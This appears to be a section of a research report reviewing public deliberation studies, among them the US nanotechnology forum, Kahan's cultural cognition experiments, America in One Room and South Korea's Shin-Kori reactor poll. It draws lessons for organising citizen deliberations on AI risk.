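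Participants first read a 61-page briefing. A project manager from the Danish Board of Technology and the director of an American nanotechnology project had reviewed drafts for accuracy and balance. Each group then met for a weekend in its own area, where a facilitator helped members discuss the briefing and list their concerns. Next, people from all six groups exchanged typed messages in online sessions. Five experts, including a specialist in brain implants, a specialist in medical regulation and a philosopher, answered questions in some of these sessions. Finally, each group met in person for another weekend and wrote a report that all its members could accept. The organisers paid $500 to everyone who finished.

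The briefing included fictional scenes from the future, which scientists had checked for plausibility. One, written like an advertisement, describes a chip that feeds information into the user's brain overnight. As the brain comes to depend on the chip, the user gradually becomes unable to sleep without a magnetic cage locked onto the head and neck. Many readers probably disliked the idea.

Few Republicans had applied. Of those selected, 44% were Democrats and 9% were Republicans, compared with 36% and 27% of the country. Nearly a third had been to graduate school, compared with 9% nationally.

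### Which opinions changed

By the end, participants knew more and had opinions about human enhancement in general. The share who saw more risk than benefit and the share who saw more benefit than risk had each grown by more than 20 points. Cobb also asked about five imaginary devices, and those answers shifted mostly in one direction.

| Device | Opposed before | Opposed after | In favour before | In favour after |
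|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implants that send information from one person's brain to another's | 30% | 51% | 31% | 11% |
| Brain enhancements that take in information during sleep | 27% | 40% | 37% | 26% |
| Drugs that stop prisoners from escaping | 41% | 51% | 34% | 26% |
| Bionic eyes that zoom and magnify | 14% | 36% | 32% | 29% |
| Implants that detect disease early | 1% | 3% | 89% | 89% |

The change on the prison drugs could be due to chance. The changes on the brain implants and the bionic eyes were statistically significant.

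The share of participants who neither favoured nor opposed the brain-to-brain implants was 39% before the forum and 38% afterwards, so the 20-point fall in support was a net move from support to opposition. On bionic eyes, the undecided share fell from 54% to 35%, and nearly all the net change went to opposition. Deliberation therefore led people to form opinions on the general question and on bionic eyes, but it seems to have changed opinions they already held on the brain implants.

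Almost all the participants supported early detection of disease throughout, so they were not turning against technology as a whole. Cobb notes that national polls at the time found much the same, with Americans backing enhancement only where it was closely tied to health. So a month of discussion may have brought an unusually liberal and educated group of volunteers to a position that the wider public already held.

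Policy views moved in a similar direction. When participants rated how far government should increase or cut spending on enhancement research, the average fell from 7.3 to 6.3 on a scale from 1 to 11. The share who thought society should avoid technologies that interfere with natural human development rose from 39% to 53%. The share with very little confidence in business to protect the public from nanotechnology's risks rose from 44% to 59%, while the share who were not sure fell from 15% to zero.

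All six groups asked in their reports for effective regulation, though some wanted a new agency and others a stronger Food and Drug Administration. All six also wanted the public to be better informed, including through more panels like their own. Five wanted funders to prioritize treating disease over enhancement. In another American study, published with support from the Pew Charitable Trusts, 55% of participants also thought that government had to impose mandatory controls on nanotechnology, and a further 33% were unsure whether voluntary standards would be enough.

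Before the forum, 33% of participants preferred to deliberate face to face, 18% preferred online and 49% liked both equally. Afterwards, 70% preferred face to face and only 3% online. This is useful to organisers who need people to return for a second weekend, but it doesn't show that meeting in person changed minds more, because every group had the same mix of formats. The online sessions were typed, so people might well have rated a modern video call higher.

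### Two accounts of the same forum

In June 2008, North Carolina State University, where two of the organisers worked, told the press that the forum had made people more worried. *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns* reports that the share of participants who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 82% before the forum to 66% afterwards. In Cobb's paper, however, the share who saw more benefit than risk rose from 23% to 46%.

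Both results appear in Hamlett and colleagues' official report as answers to separate questions. One question asked people how certain they were that the benefits would exceed the risks. The other asked them to compare risks and benefits, with "no opinion" as an option. More than half chose that option at the start, so the 82% can't be a share of all participants on the second question.

The two questions agree better than they seem to. If you take Cobb's figures and leave out everyone who had no opinion or thought the risks and benefits were equal, the share on the side of benefits also falls:

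before: 23 ÷ (23 + 6) = 79%

after: 46 ÷ (46 + 28) = 62%

That is a drop of 17 points, compared with 16 in the press release. At the start, the few people who had taken a side were overwhelmingly optimistic. By the end, many more had taken a side, and they were more divided.

Hamlett and colleagues clearly left out undecided people when they reported that the share who wanted insurers to pay for most enhancements fell from 74% to 55%. Cobb, who kept unsure people in the total, gives 40% and 38% for the same question. The larger drop came almost entirely from unsure people deciding that individuals should pay for themselves. Hamlett and colleagues also report that the share who were worried about these technologies rose from 65% to 80%, while 98% were hopeful both before and after. These figures appear to omit people who had no feelings either way.

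Cobb's version is the better guide because most participants started with no opinion. The press release was accurate about the question it covered, but its headline claimed that education increases public concern, and it didn't mention that the number of people who saw net benefits had doubled. Reports on AI deliberations could make the same mistake by leaving out the people who answered "don't know".

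### Did the majority pull the others along?

People in these groups may have changed their minds because of pressure rather than argument. Cobb tested for what critics call a polarization cascade, in which people adopt the majority's view because most of the group holds it. If eight of a group's twelve members lean towards banning a device, the group will hear more arguments for a ban than against it because more people are there to make them. Some of the other four may keep quiet or give in. Each person who switches adds to the majority, so the group ends up more one-sided than it began, even if nobody has offered a good argument.

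Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, has done most to publicise this danger. In 2005 he, David Schkade and Reid Hastie asked small groups in Colorado to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal, and groups from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. Participants talked mainly with people who already agreed with them.

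Cobb reasoned that a cascade would move a group's average opinion further in the direction it already leaned and narrow the spread of opinions within the group. He scored each person's view as 1 (more risk than benefit), 2 (equal) or 3 (more benefit than risk), and compared the six groups' averages.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Moved further the way it leaned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2.1 | 2.3 | Yes |
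| California | 2.4 | 2.3 | No |
| Colorado | 1.8 | 2.2 | No |
| Georgia | 2.3 | 2.3 | No |
| New Hampshire | 2.0 | 2.2 | Did not lean either way |
| Wisconsin | 2.5 | 2.1 | No |

Only the Arizona group shifted as expected in a cascade. The Colorado group had the only statistically significant change, moving from the risk side to the benefit side. Opinions also became more spread out in every group except Wisconsin's.

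Cobb repeated the test on how worried and how hopeful people were. Every group began on the unworried side, so a cascade should have made them all less worried. Only Wisconsin became less worried, by a tenth of a point. The results for hope fit a cascade a little better, since every group began hopeful and four of the six became slightly more so. Across the three questions, the groups moved as a cascade predicts in 6 of 17 possible cases, and none of those six changes was statistically significant.

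Cobb's tests show no sign of a large cascade, but they don't justify his conclusion that he can rule out social pressure as the cause of the changes. The groups had between 6 and 14 members who answered both surveys, and in California the comparison on worry rests on three people. Tests on groups this small could easily miss a moderate cascade.

Participants' answers about their own reports also suggest that they had not just given in to the majority in the meetings. About 90% agreed that their group's report reflected what they personally wanted. Asked about the details, 81% endorsed almost every major point, 16% objected to a few and 3% objected to many. If people had gone along while privately disagreeing, more of them would probably have said so in the survey, although some may not have wanted to disown a report they had just helped write.

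This forum was also probably less prone to cascades than one on a familiar subject would be, because most participants arrived without an opinion and there was hardly a majority to follow. Cobb makes this point and warns that a more contentious subject might give a different result. A group discussing AI today would include people who use it every day, people who fear losing their jobs to it and perhaps people who have campaigned against a data centre.

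The six groups also shifted in the same direction on all five devices, except that California differed on the prison drugs. If local majorities had driven the changes, groups that started with different views should have moved further apart. A more likely cause is something that all the groups shared, such as the briefing, the experts or the online sessions. Cobb says he doesn't know whether deliberation was necessary, or whether something cheaper would have had the same effect.

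### What balanced information does without discussion

The experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues tested the effect of balanced information alone, which is cheaper to provide than deliberation. In December 2006, 1,862 Americans took part online for about ten minutes. About 1,500 read only a short definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read two paragraphs, in random order. One listed possible benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing, better treatment of disease and cheaper energy. The other listed possible risks, including harm to people who breathe in tiny particles and invisible devices for spying. Everyone then answered whether the benefits would outweigh the risks.

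*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes an experiment in which giving people information about nanotechnology hardly changed average opinion. Among those given information, 57% saw more benefit than risk and 38% saw more risk than benefit, compared with 53% and 36% of those given none. Many observers had expected people to come to like nanotechnology as they learned about it, and surveys seemed to support them. In the experiment too, 81% of people who had already heard at least something about nanotechnology saw more benefit than risk, compared with 47% of everyone else.

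Braman and colleagues found evidence that may explain why people had misread the surveys. Those who knew about nanotechnology were also less worried about nuclear power, GM food, mad cow disease and private gun ownership. Reading about nanotechnology can't have made them less worried about guns, so some trait probably made the same people both curious about new technology and less prone to worry. For the same reason, the finding above that people with practical experience of an AI application think better of it may not show that experience improves their opinion.

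Average opinion did not change because the information moved people with different values in opposite directions. The researchers had measured everyone's values on two scales, one from hierarchical (comfortable with differences in rank and authority) to egalitarian, and the other from individualist (in favor of free markets and wary of government) to communitarian. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008) reports that, without information, about 61% of both hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians saw more benefit than risk. With information, 86% of hierarchical individualists and 23% of egalitarian communitarians did. Kahan reproduces this result in a later chapter, *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*.

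Those percentages are predictions from a statistical model, not counts of people's answers, and they exaggerate how far the groups moved apart. The raw averages are on a scale from 1 to 4, where a higher score means more benefit. Without information, hierarchical individualists averaged 2.65 and egalitarian communitarians 2.73. With information, the averages were 2.81 and 2.57. The two groups swapped places and the gap between them tripled, but only from 0.08 to 0.24 of a point. The information group was also small once the researchers had divided it into four combinations of values. The experiment is good evidence that balanced facts can push people apart, but rather weak evidence that the effect is as large as 63 percentage points.

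Kahan argues that people judge a risk partly by what it would mean for the way of life they value. Someone who resents big business is therefore more inclined than someone who admires enterprise to believe in a danger that would justify restricting business. Most people in the experiment had no earlier opinion of nanotechnology, so they relied on their general attitude to technology and the environment.

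This might explain Cobb's finding that knowledge scores did not account for people's opinions. Those who started without an opinion moved in both directions, as one would expect if they had sorted themselves by values. However, Cobb tested for group pressure and does not report whether people's values predicted which side they took. The forum also had very few Republicans. Kahan's hierarchical individualists are more common on the right, and a group with hardly any of them can't show whether discussion would have narrowed the gap between them and everyone else.

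The research team found one way to narrow the divide in opinion. In a second experiment, with about 1,600 Americans, they attributed arguments about nanotechnology to fictional policy experts whose values were easy to guess. People tended to agree with the expert who seemed to share their values, whichever side that expert took. When people saw experts with values like their own on both sides, opinions moved closer together. Kahan and Rejeski suggest that people then had to pay attention to the arguments because they could no longer rely on the expert's identity.

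Organisers of a deliberation on AI could apply this when choosing experts. If the expert who is worried about catastrophe comes across as a campaigner against big technology companies, and the one who is not comes across as an entrepreneur, participants may simply side with the one whose values they share. The panel should therefore also include a business-minded expert who is worried and a critic of business who is not. The nanotechnology forum chose its experts by field and apparently gave little thought to this. Kahan and Rejeski caution that the experts in the test were invented, and that researchers would have to repeat it with real ones before anyone relied on the result.

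In their third experiment, some participants read about using nanotechnology against other dangers, such as arsenic in groundwater or biological attacks. They came away thinking that nanotechnology itself was more dangerous, perhaps because the examples had made them anxious. A speaker who tries to reassure people by opening with what AI can do against engineered pandemics might also make AI seem more dangerous.

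### Evidence from Britain and South Carolina

Britain's first citizens' jury on nanotechnology, NanoJury UK, took place in 2005. Its backers included Greenpeace, the *Guardian* newspaper and university researchers from Cambridge and Newcastle. About 20 residents of Halifax, a town in northern England, met over several weeks to question experts. The jurors chose one topic, young people and exclusion, and the funders and organisers chose the other, nanotechnology.

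Two accounts of the jury differ on how well it went. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon (2006), in *Reflecting upon the UK's Citizens' Jury on Nanotechnologies*, call it a successful first step. The jurors' recommendations took a balanced view of nanotechnology, so Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon think scientists and companies need not fear that public engagement will bring out only worries. Singh (2008), in *The UK Nanojury as 'upstream' public engagement*, thinks the jury exposed a flaw in upstream engagement. Nanotechnology had so little to do with the jurors' everyday lives that the discussion lost touch with those lives. He would start from people's experience and work towards the technology.

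Both may be right, because a group can reach sensible conclusions about a subject it would never have picked. The jury can't show how much anyone's mind changed, since its recommendations record only the jurors' final views. But Singh's objection matters for AI, because the organisers will usually have chosen the topic of a deliberation on catastrophic AI risk. When the people of Halifax could choose, they chose a problem in their own town, much as Americans in the message tests described above preferred warnings about jobs and children to warnings about extinction.

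For *Deliberating the risks of nanotechnologies for energy and health applications* (2009), Pidgeon, Harthorn and colleagues ran four simultaneous half-day workshops, split between the United States and Britain, to see whether national history affected people's views. Participants in both countries talked more about benefits than risks and had a high regard for science, although there was reason to expect the countries to differ, since Americans had been eating GM food for years without much protest. The use of the technology mattered more than the country, and people in both countries liked nanotechnology for energy much better than for health and human enhancement. There were smaller differences between the countries, such as in how much people trusted companies and government.

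Half-day workshops may be too short for worries to develop. In the American forum, which lasted a month, concern rose along with hope, and in the British GM groups, which met twice over a fortnight, concern rose more than hope did. But the workshops also dealt with energy, which the forum did not, so the comparison can't separate the effects of time and subject. It still suggests that an organiser who asks about AI in medicine, weapons and running a power grid will learn more than one who asks about "AI" in general.

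None of these exercises had a control group. The closest substitute is a study of people who did not deliberate, published in *Risk Analysis* in 2011. Susanna Priest and colleagues followed 76 South Carolina residents for three years and found that their concern about nanotechnology grew little. If ordinary news and conversation had so little effect in three years, they are unlikely to have caused much of the change in the national forum's participants in one month. This comparison is rough because the two groups lived in different places and answered different questions, and being in a study for years may itself affect what people notice. Still, it makes the forum's results somewhat more convincing.

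### Who decides what a good change looks like?

Organisers of these events choose the subject, the participants, the briefing, the experts and the survey questions. Critics argue that they thereby decide in advance how participants should change. The benefits counted in the survey are knowing more facts, feeling more confident, trusting other people more and having an opinion. Cobb acknowledges a version of this criticism, that the events are "top-down". He cites work on the question by Powell and Daniel Kleinman, who was the faculty leader of the forum's Wisconsin group.

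Some of the research supports the critics. Kahan and Rejeski say they want to spare nanotechnology the political conflict that held back nuclear power and GM crops. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon present the Halifax jury's moderate views as reassurance for business. These aims don't make the data wrong, but someone who thinks the public was right to resist GM crops would not share them. With AI, the bias may well run the other way, because an organiser who fears a catastrophe can easily mistake growing worry for understanding.

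The same objection applies to counting a drop in "no opinion" answers as progress, since a person can have good reasons to hold no opinion on a device that does not exist. Some survey questions did let participants say they were unsure. After a month of discussion, 26% of the forum's participants were still unsure whether wealth or government should determine who gets enhancements. Cobb takes this as a sign that the opinions people did form were meaningful.

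Hamlett and colleagues answer that participants had a good deal of control over which issues they raised and wrote the reports themselves. The results partly support this. Groups brought up privacy, health insurance, terrorism and the right to refuse enhancement. The National Science Foundation, a federal agency that pays for nanotechnology research, funded the forum, yet participants left wanting the government to spend less on enhancement research than they had wanted at the start. This suggests that the organisers were not steering them towards approval. Cobb adds that deliberation does not guarantee a change in any particular direction, and that it produces better opinions because people are better informed.

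This reply is convincing about the direction of the changes but less so about the agenda. Hamlett and colleagues accept that the briefing framed the inquiry, and the participants were reacting partly to scenes that the organisers had commissioned. Scenes with more cures and no cage might have produced less opposition to brain implants. Organisers could test this by giving some groups a briefing written by enthusiasts and others one written by critics. Whether the groups ended up with the same views would show whether the discussion or the briefing caused most of the change.

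The participants seem to have doubted their influence. After the forum they felt slightly more competent to take part in politics, but slightly less sure that officials cared what people like them thought. Cobb blames this loss of confidence on the forum's weak connection to government. The organisers had promised only to circulate the reports as widely as they could, and a year later several of them briefed a group of members of Congress interested in nanotechnology.

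## Deliberative polls with control groups, and which part of the process changes minds

Cobb showed that opinions changed during the American nanotechnology forum, but could not show how much of the change the forum caused or which part of the forum mattered. Deliberative polls are better suited to both questions because they involve far more people, and because some organisers have surveyed a control group or given different people different parts of the process.

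The American political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll around 1990 and helped run the first national one in Britain in 1994. He wrote in *Why deliberative polling?* that organisers had used the method 107 times in 27 countries by 2017.

### From random sample to final survey

A deliberative poll starts as an ordinary opinion poll. The organisers question a random sample about specific proposals before anyone has seen any material, then invite the respondents to spend a weekend together. Meanwhile, an advisory committee with members on different sides of the issue checks a booklet that sets out the arguments for and against each proposal.

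At the event, the organisers assign people at random to small groups, each with a trained moderator who takes the group through the arguments without giving an opinion. Each group agrees on questions to ask. All the groups then gather to put these questions to a panel of experts or politicians who disagree with one another, and the small groups meet again to discuss the next subject. At the end, participants privately answer the same questions they answered at the start.

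A deliberative poll has no vote, show of hands or joint report. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that this removes much of the pressure to go along with the majority, which worried critics of the nanotechnology forum. The drawback is that participants can only rate options that someone else has written, so they can't propose a new compromise as a citizens' jury can.

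### A weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, 526 registered voters travelled to Dallas for a four-day event called America in One Room. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, had recruited them from its national panel, and all but three stayed to the end. Another 844 people from the same panel formed the control group. They answered the same questions at about the same times but did not see the participants' booklet or take part in any discussion.

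The participants met in groups of about 13 for 90-minute sessions on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised, meaning that at least 15% of one party had chosen 0, at least 15% of the other had chosen 10, and most other members of each party with an opinion leaned the same way as their party's extreme. The table shows some proposals on which one party moved a long way.

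| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before they can apply to stay | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Keep protecting immigrants who arrived illegally as children | Republicans | 36% | 61% |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | Republicans | 69% | 48% |
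| Give every newborn a government savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Enrol everyone in a more generous Medicare | Democrats | 70% | 56% |

The parties ended closer together on 22 of the 26 polarised proposals, while the control group's views hardly changed. Fishkin and colleagues found that the narrowing was statistically significant compared with the control group on 20 of the 26. But the parties moved slightly further apart on the Green New Deal, and they moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had not been polarised.

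Republicans moved towards Democrats on immigration, and Democrats moved towards Republicans on expensive programmes, partly because they worried about the national debt. A booklet slanted towards one party would not have produced shifts in both directions. But participants ended up friendlier to trade and immigration and warier of costly promises, which is roughly where many economists already stood, and the organisers' choice of experts might have contributed to that.

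Participants who started at 0 or 10 moved a lot on all 26 proposals. Some would have moved through ordinary wavering, since someone who starts at 10 can only move down. Control group members who started at 0 or 10 also moved, but on every proposal they moved significantly less than the participants did.

Participants' feelings about the other party also changed. On a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), the rating of Republicans by Democrats who took part rose from 19.5 to 32.6, while the rating by Democrats in the control group fell from 21.8 to 21.1.

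difference-in-differences = (32.6 − 19.5) − (21.1 − 21.8) = 13.1 + 0.7 = 13.8 points

Republicans warmed to Democrats by 14.9 points on the same calculation. Both parties' ratings of each other were still far below 50.

The main weakness of the comparison is self-selection, because the control group only agreed to fill in surveys, while the participants agreed to spend a long weekend arguing about politics with strangers. Another weakness is that one of the researchers invented the method. Still, a 39-point shift is hard to explain by recruitment alone when the control group barely moved.

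It is uncertain how well this carries over to AI, because AI has not yet divided the parties and many people's opinions on it are unsettled. South Korea's experiment with deliberation is a closer match, because it dealt with a technology that could cause a disaster and over a third of the public was undecided.

### Two unfinished reactors

Moon Jae-in became South Korea's president in 2017 after promising to move the country away from nuclear power. He halted work on two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which were almost 30% built and had cost about $1.4 billion. Builders and local residents protested, so he handed the question to a commission. Jung (2017), in *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*, reported that Moon promised to follow its decision "no matter what".

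According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, the commission polled about 20,000 people, of whom 5,981 were willing to take part. From these it drew 500 who resembled the wider sample in age, sex and opinion on the reactors. Of the 500, 478 came to an orientation day and 471 finished, a low drop-out rate for a month-long process.

Participants first studied at home with a 70-page sourcebook and 11 video lectures, and they could send in questions. Each side wrote a chapter of the sourcebook, and the commission reversed the order of the two chapters in half the copies. In mid-October participants met for three days in the city of Cheonan to discuss safety, the economy and other topics. For each topic, both sides gave presentations, groups of nine or ten talked for an hour, and each group then put one question to each side. A side had two minutes to answer,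 two to rebut its opponents and one for a last reply.

The commission's published figures show how opinion moved.

| When | Resume building | Stop for good | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of about 20,000, before the panel met | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Panel, start of the three-day forum | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| Panel, end of the forum | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |

When everyone had to choose in the final survey, 59.5% wanted to resume building and 40.5% wanted to stop. Most of the change was among people who had been undecided. *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) reports about 130 undecided participants just before the forum and about 13 after it, close to what the table implies. Young people's views shifted the most. The commission's head said that many in their 20s and 30s had changed their views, and support for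 resuming construction among people in their 20s rose from about 18% in the first survey to about 57% in the last.

Many news reports took the result as a swing towards nuclear power. But if you leave out the undecided, the balance between the two sides barely changed:

before: 36.6 ÷ (36.6 + 27.6) = 57% for resuming

after: 57.2 ÷ (57.2 + 39.4) = 59% for resuming

The undecided split in much the same way as people who already had an opinion. So deliberation gave about a third of the panel a view but did little to change the overall balance between the two sides, though young people shifted more than the panel as a whole.

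Participants' priorities stayed much the same during the forum. Kim and colleagues compared participants' ratings of the importance of safety, cost, a stable electricity supply and other considerations at the start and end, and only the rating for effects on industry changed significantly. People who cared most about a stable supply and cost tended to choose resumption, and those who cared most about safety and the environment tended to choose stopping. The forum may have helped people work out which option fitted the priorities they already had. Kim and colleagues worked at a graduate school run by Korea's state power company, an interested party, but they used the commission's data.

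A yes-or-no question would have missed the panel's views on nuclear power in general. Of the participants, 53.2% wanted less of it, 35.5% wanted the same amount and 9.7% wanted more. They rated the importance of safety at 6.7 out of 7 on average. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, notes that Japanese media reported the result as a public rejection of Moon's policy. She infers that participants wanted to move away from nuclear power but thought the country could not replace it at once.

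Supporters of both sides criticized the process. The Korean Nuclear Society (2017), which wanted the reactors finished, complained that opponents had accepted only 2 of the 19 corrections its side proposed to their chapter and put another 5 in footnotes. Nuclear experts had checked the numbers in the sourcebook, but nobody had checked the other claims. Participants said an hour was too short for a discussion among nine or ten people, especially since they spent part of it drafting the group's question.

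Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, raise the more serious possibility that the last speech swayed the final survey. Just before that survey, a speaker against the reactors described residents near another plant who were demanding help to move away. Participants' written answers then mentioned local people and companies 189 times, although the material had hardly touched on compensation. Kim and Yim blame recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one heard last. But 119 of those mentions were about what the government should do if it cancelled the reactors, and many of the 119 concerned compensation for residents and local firms, who would have lost money and jobs. That worry is obvious even without a speech, and the speaker's side lost the vote. Organisers can easily guard against the problem by tossing a coin to decide which side speaks last in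 each group, or by showing recorded closing speeches in different orders.

The commission did not use a control group, although Fishkin had recommended interviewing one drawn from the original 20,000. National polls stayed close to evenly divided that autumn, so the news alone is unlikely to have turned a quarter of the panel from undecided to decided in three days. Hwang's *Public deliberation in Korean society* also finds flaws in how representative and inclusive the exercise was. Only about 30% of the people polled were willing to take part.

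### Reading, questioning, talking and thinking

Deliberative polls give people balanced reading, experts to question, conversation with people who disagree, and time to think. If the reading alone changed people's minds, a government could send everyone a booklet instead of paying for a weekend event.

In the 1994 British poll, about 300 people spent a weekend in Manchester discussing crime. The share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57% to 38%. Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Roger Jowell found that the participants who learned the most changed their policy views the most. This suggests that learning matters, but people could have learned from the booklet, the experts or each other. However, David Sanders tested five explanations, including learning, for the opinion changes at Europolis, a 2009 deliberative poll of European Union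 citizens, and found none of them satisfactory.

Cynthia Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues went further in New Haven, Connecticut, in 2002. About 130 residents of the city and surrounding towns discussed whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share some of their property tax revenue. Everyone received reading material on both subjects. The researchers randomly assigned half of the groups to discuss the airport first and half to discuss taxes first, and surveyed everyone between the two sessions. By then, each half had discussed one subject and only read about the other, so each served as a control group for the other.

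Discussion changed views about tax sharing much more than views about the airport. Residents had argued over the airport for years, but few had thought about tax sharing. This fits Kalla and Broockman's account of when campaigns persuade. Loss of control over advanced AI is still more like tax sharing in this respect, since most people have given it little thought.

Fishkin and colleagues cite the New Haven study, along with a deliberative poll on natural gas in Tanzania, as evidence that people who only receive information change their minds little or not at all. Other researchers have found nearly the opposite. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied a 12-person Australian citizens' jury on the future of a rough road through a rainforest. The jurors' views changed more while they were visiting the site, reading and hearing from experts than during the formal discussion that followed. In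 Pittsburgh, Peter Muhlberger and Lori Weber randomly assigned 568 residents to discuss school policy in person, discuss it online, or read and think about it alone. People learned from the reading, but discussion did not measurably add to what they knew.

Three deliberations on nuclear power allow a rough comparison of the stages, because organisers surveyed people at the beginning, on arrival at the main event, and at the end. Matsui (2020), in *Nuclear Policy Decision Making and Deliberative Democracy*, compares the Korean poll with one that Japan's government held in 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident, in which support for abolishing nuclear power grew. In 2020 South Korea also asked residents near the Wolseong power station whether to build more storage for its spent fuel. The table shows those results, from the Asia Business Daily's *Wolseong Nuclear Plant Avoids Shutdown*,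 alongside the official Japanese and Korean figures.

| Deliberation | Option that gained support | Change before the main event | Change during it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2012 | No nuclear power by 2030 | +8.5 points | +5.6 points |
| Shin-Kori, 2017 | Resume building | +8.1 points | +12.5 points |
| Wolseong, 2020 | Build more storage | +21.4 points | +1.4 points |

At Wolseong, support had already reached 80% when the closing session began, so it had little room to rise further. In Japan, more than half of the change came before the discussions began. Some of it may have been due to the large protests against nuclear power in Tokyo that summer rather than to the booklets. None of the three had a control group that could show how much of the change came from outside events.

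These results seem to conflict with New Haven's because they measure something different. The people who changed their views early in Japan and Korea had already agreed to take part. They knew they would soon have to discuss the subject with strangers, and possibly question an expert in front of hundreds of people, which gave them a strong reason to do the reading that someone who just gets the same booklet by post doesn't have.

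Kevin Esterling, Michael Neblo and David Lazer found good evidence in 2006 that the prospect of discussion can change people before and around the discussion itself. They recruited 12 members of Congress to discuss immigration online with small groups of constituents chosen at random. Constituents who had the chance to take part learned more about immigration policy, mainly by paying more attention to the subject outside the sessions. The gain was about as large among people who had known little about politics as among those who had known a lot. If organisers had removed the meeting to save money, they would probably have lost much of the effect of the reading as well.

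Discussion may also affect how people use what they read. In Kahan's nanotechnology experiment, balanced information alone made people with different values disagree slightly more. In Dallas, people with different politics read balanced information and then talked to each other, and most of their differences narrowed. The subjects and methods were so different that this comparison is only suggestive. A better test would give everyone the same booklet on AI and let a randomly chosen half discuss it in mixed groups.

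Researchers have isolated the effect of questioning experts less than that of any other part of the process. During South Korea's national deliberation on spent nuclear fuel, the share of participants who correctly answered a question on energy imports rose from 48.2% to 68.5%, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee Concludes on "Centralized Interim Storage and Disposal"*. Of the participants, 96.1% found the reading helpful and 92.6% found the expert presentations helpful, but people give similar ratings to most well-run events.

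### When everyone in the group agrees

In-person discussion can also make people more extreme, as it did in liberal groups in Boulder and conservative groups in Colorado Springs. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie formed ten groups of about six people, five in each city, and screened out people whose politics did not fit their city's reputation. Each person privately rated three proposals. The groups then discussed each proposal for about 15 minutes and tried to agree on a rating, after which everyone privately rated the proposals again.

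The shift appeared even in the private ratings. Members of each group also came to agree with each other more, so the two cities ended up further apart than they started. One explanation is the one-sided supply of arguments described above. Sunstein adds that people feel free to take a bolder version of their view when they see that others in the group share it.

The Colorado groups had no booklet, experts or facilitator, and they had to try to reach agreement. They differed from a deliberative poll in several ways besides their membership, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

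Two experiments in Finland help separate them. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä sorted 207 people by their views on immigration and put some in like-minded groups and others in mixed ones. All the groups had balanced information, a facilitator and rules about listening and giving reasons. Opponents of immigration in like-minded groups became somewhat more tolerant. In the second experiment, Kim Strandberg and colleagues set up like-minded groups with and without a facilitator and rules. Only the groups without them became more extreme. So a good facilitator with balanced material seems able to prevent most of the effect seen in Colorado, even if everyone in the room agrees.

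Mixed membership matters for other reasons. A facilitator reading out the other side's best argument can't make it as convincing as someone who believes it. The clearest evidence on mixing comes from a 2010 event on the federal budget at which nearly 3,000 Americans in 19 cities sat at randomly assigned tables. Esterling, Archon Fung and Taeku Lee found that the mix of opinions at a table affected people's views, but not in the pattern Sunstein's theory predicts. Mixing is also the most likely reason that Democrats and Republicans in Dallas came to dislike each other less, since people are unlikely to warm to opponents they never meet.

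AI safety reading groups have a facilitator, as the Finnish groups did, but their members and readings mostly lean one way, so they are more like the Boulder groups than the Dallas ones. Adding two or three strong papers by critics would be an easy improvement, and recruiting a couple of members who think the whole subject is overblown would be a better one.

### Does everyone have to be in the room?

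Travel and hotels for hundreds of people are expensive, so it matters whether a video call would work as well. In early 2003, Luskin, Fishkin and Shanto Iyengar ran two deliberative polls on American foreign policy. About 340 people met in Philadelphia for a weekend, and about 280 others talked online by voice, without video, for about an hour a week for about a month. Opinions mostly moved in the same directions in both, but usually less far online. The researchers hadn't assigned people at random to the two versions, and the online participants couldn't see each other, so the smaller changes may have had little to do with distance.

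In Finland, Grönlund, Strandberg and Staffan Himmelroos compared a face-to-face deliberation on nuclear power with a later one by webcam and found only small differences in what people learned and how their opinions changed. The gap may be even narrower with modern video. In 2021 Fishkin's team held another America in One Room entirely online, this time on climate and energy. More than 900 people took part in small groups run by an automated moderator, software that manages the queue of speakers and prompts people who have been quiet. The team again reported large shifts compared with a control group. These studies provide no strong evidence that a good online deliberation persuades people much less than one in person.

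In-person events may hold people's attention better. People who have travelled to an event like the one in Dallas have fewer distractions than people at home, who can answer the door or check their email. Only 3 of the 526 people in Dallas failed to finish. But having to travel discourages carers, people who work at weekends and people who dislike hotels, so those who attend may be less typical of the country. An online event probably starts with a broader group and loses more of it before the end.

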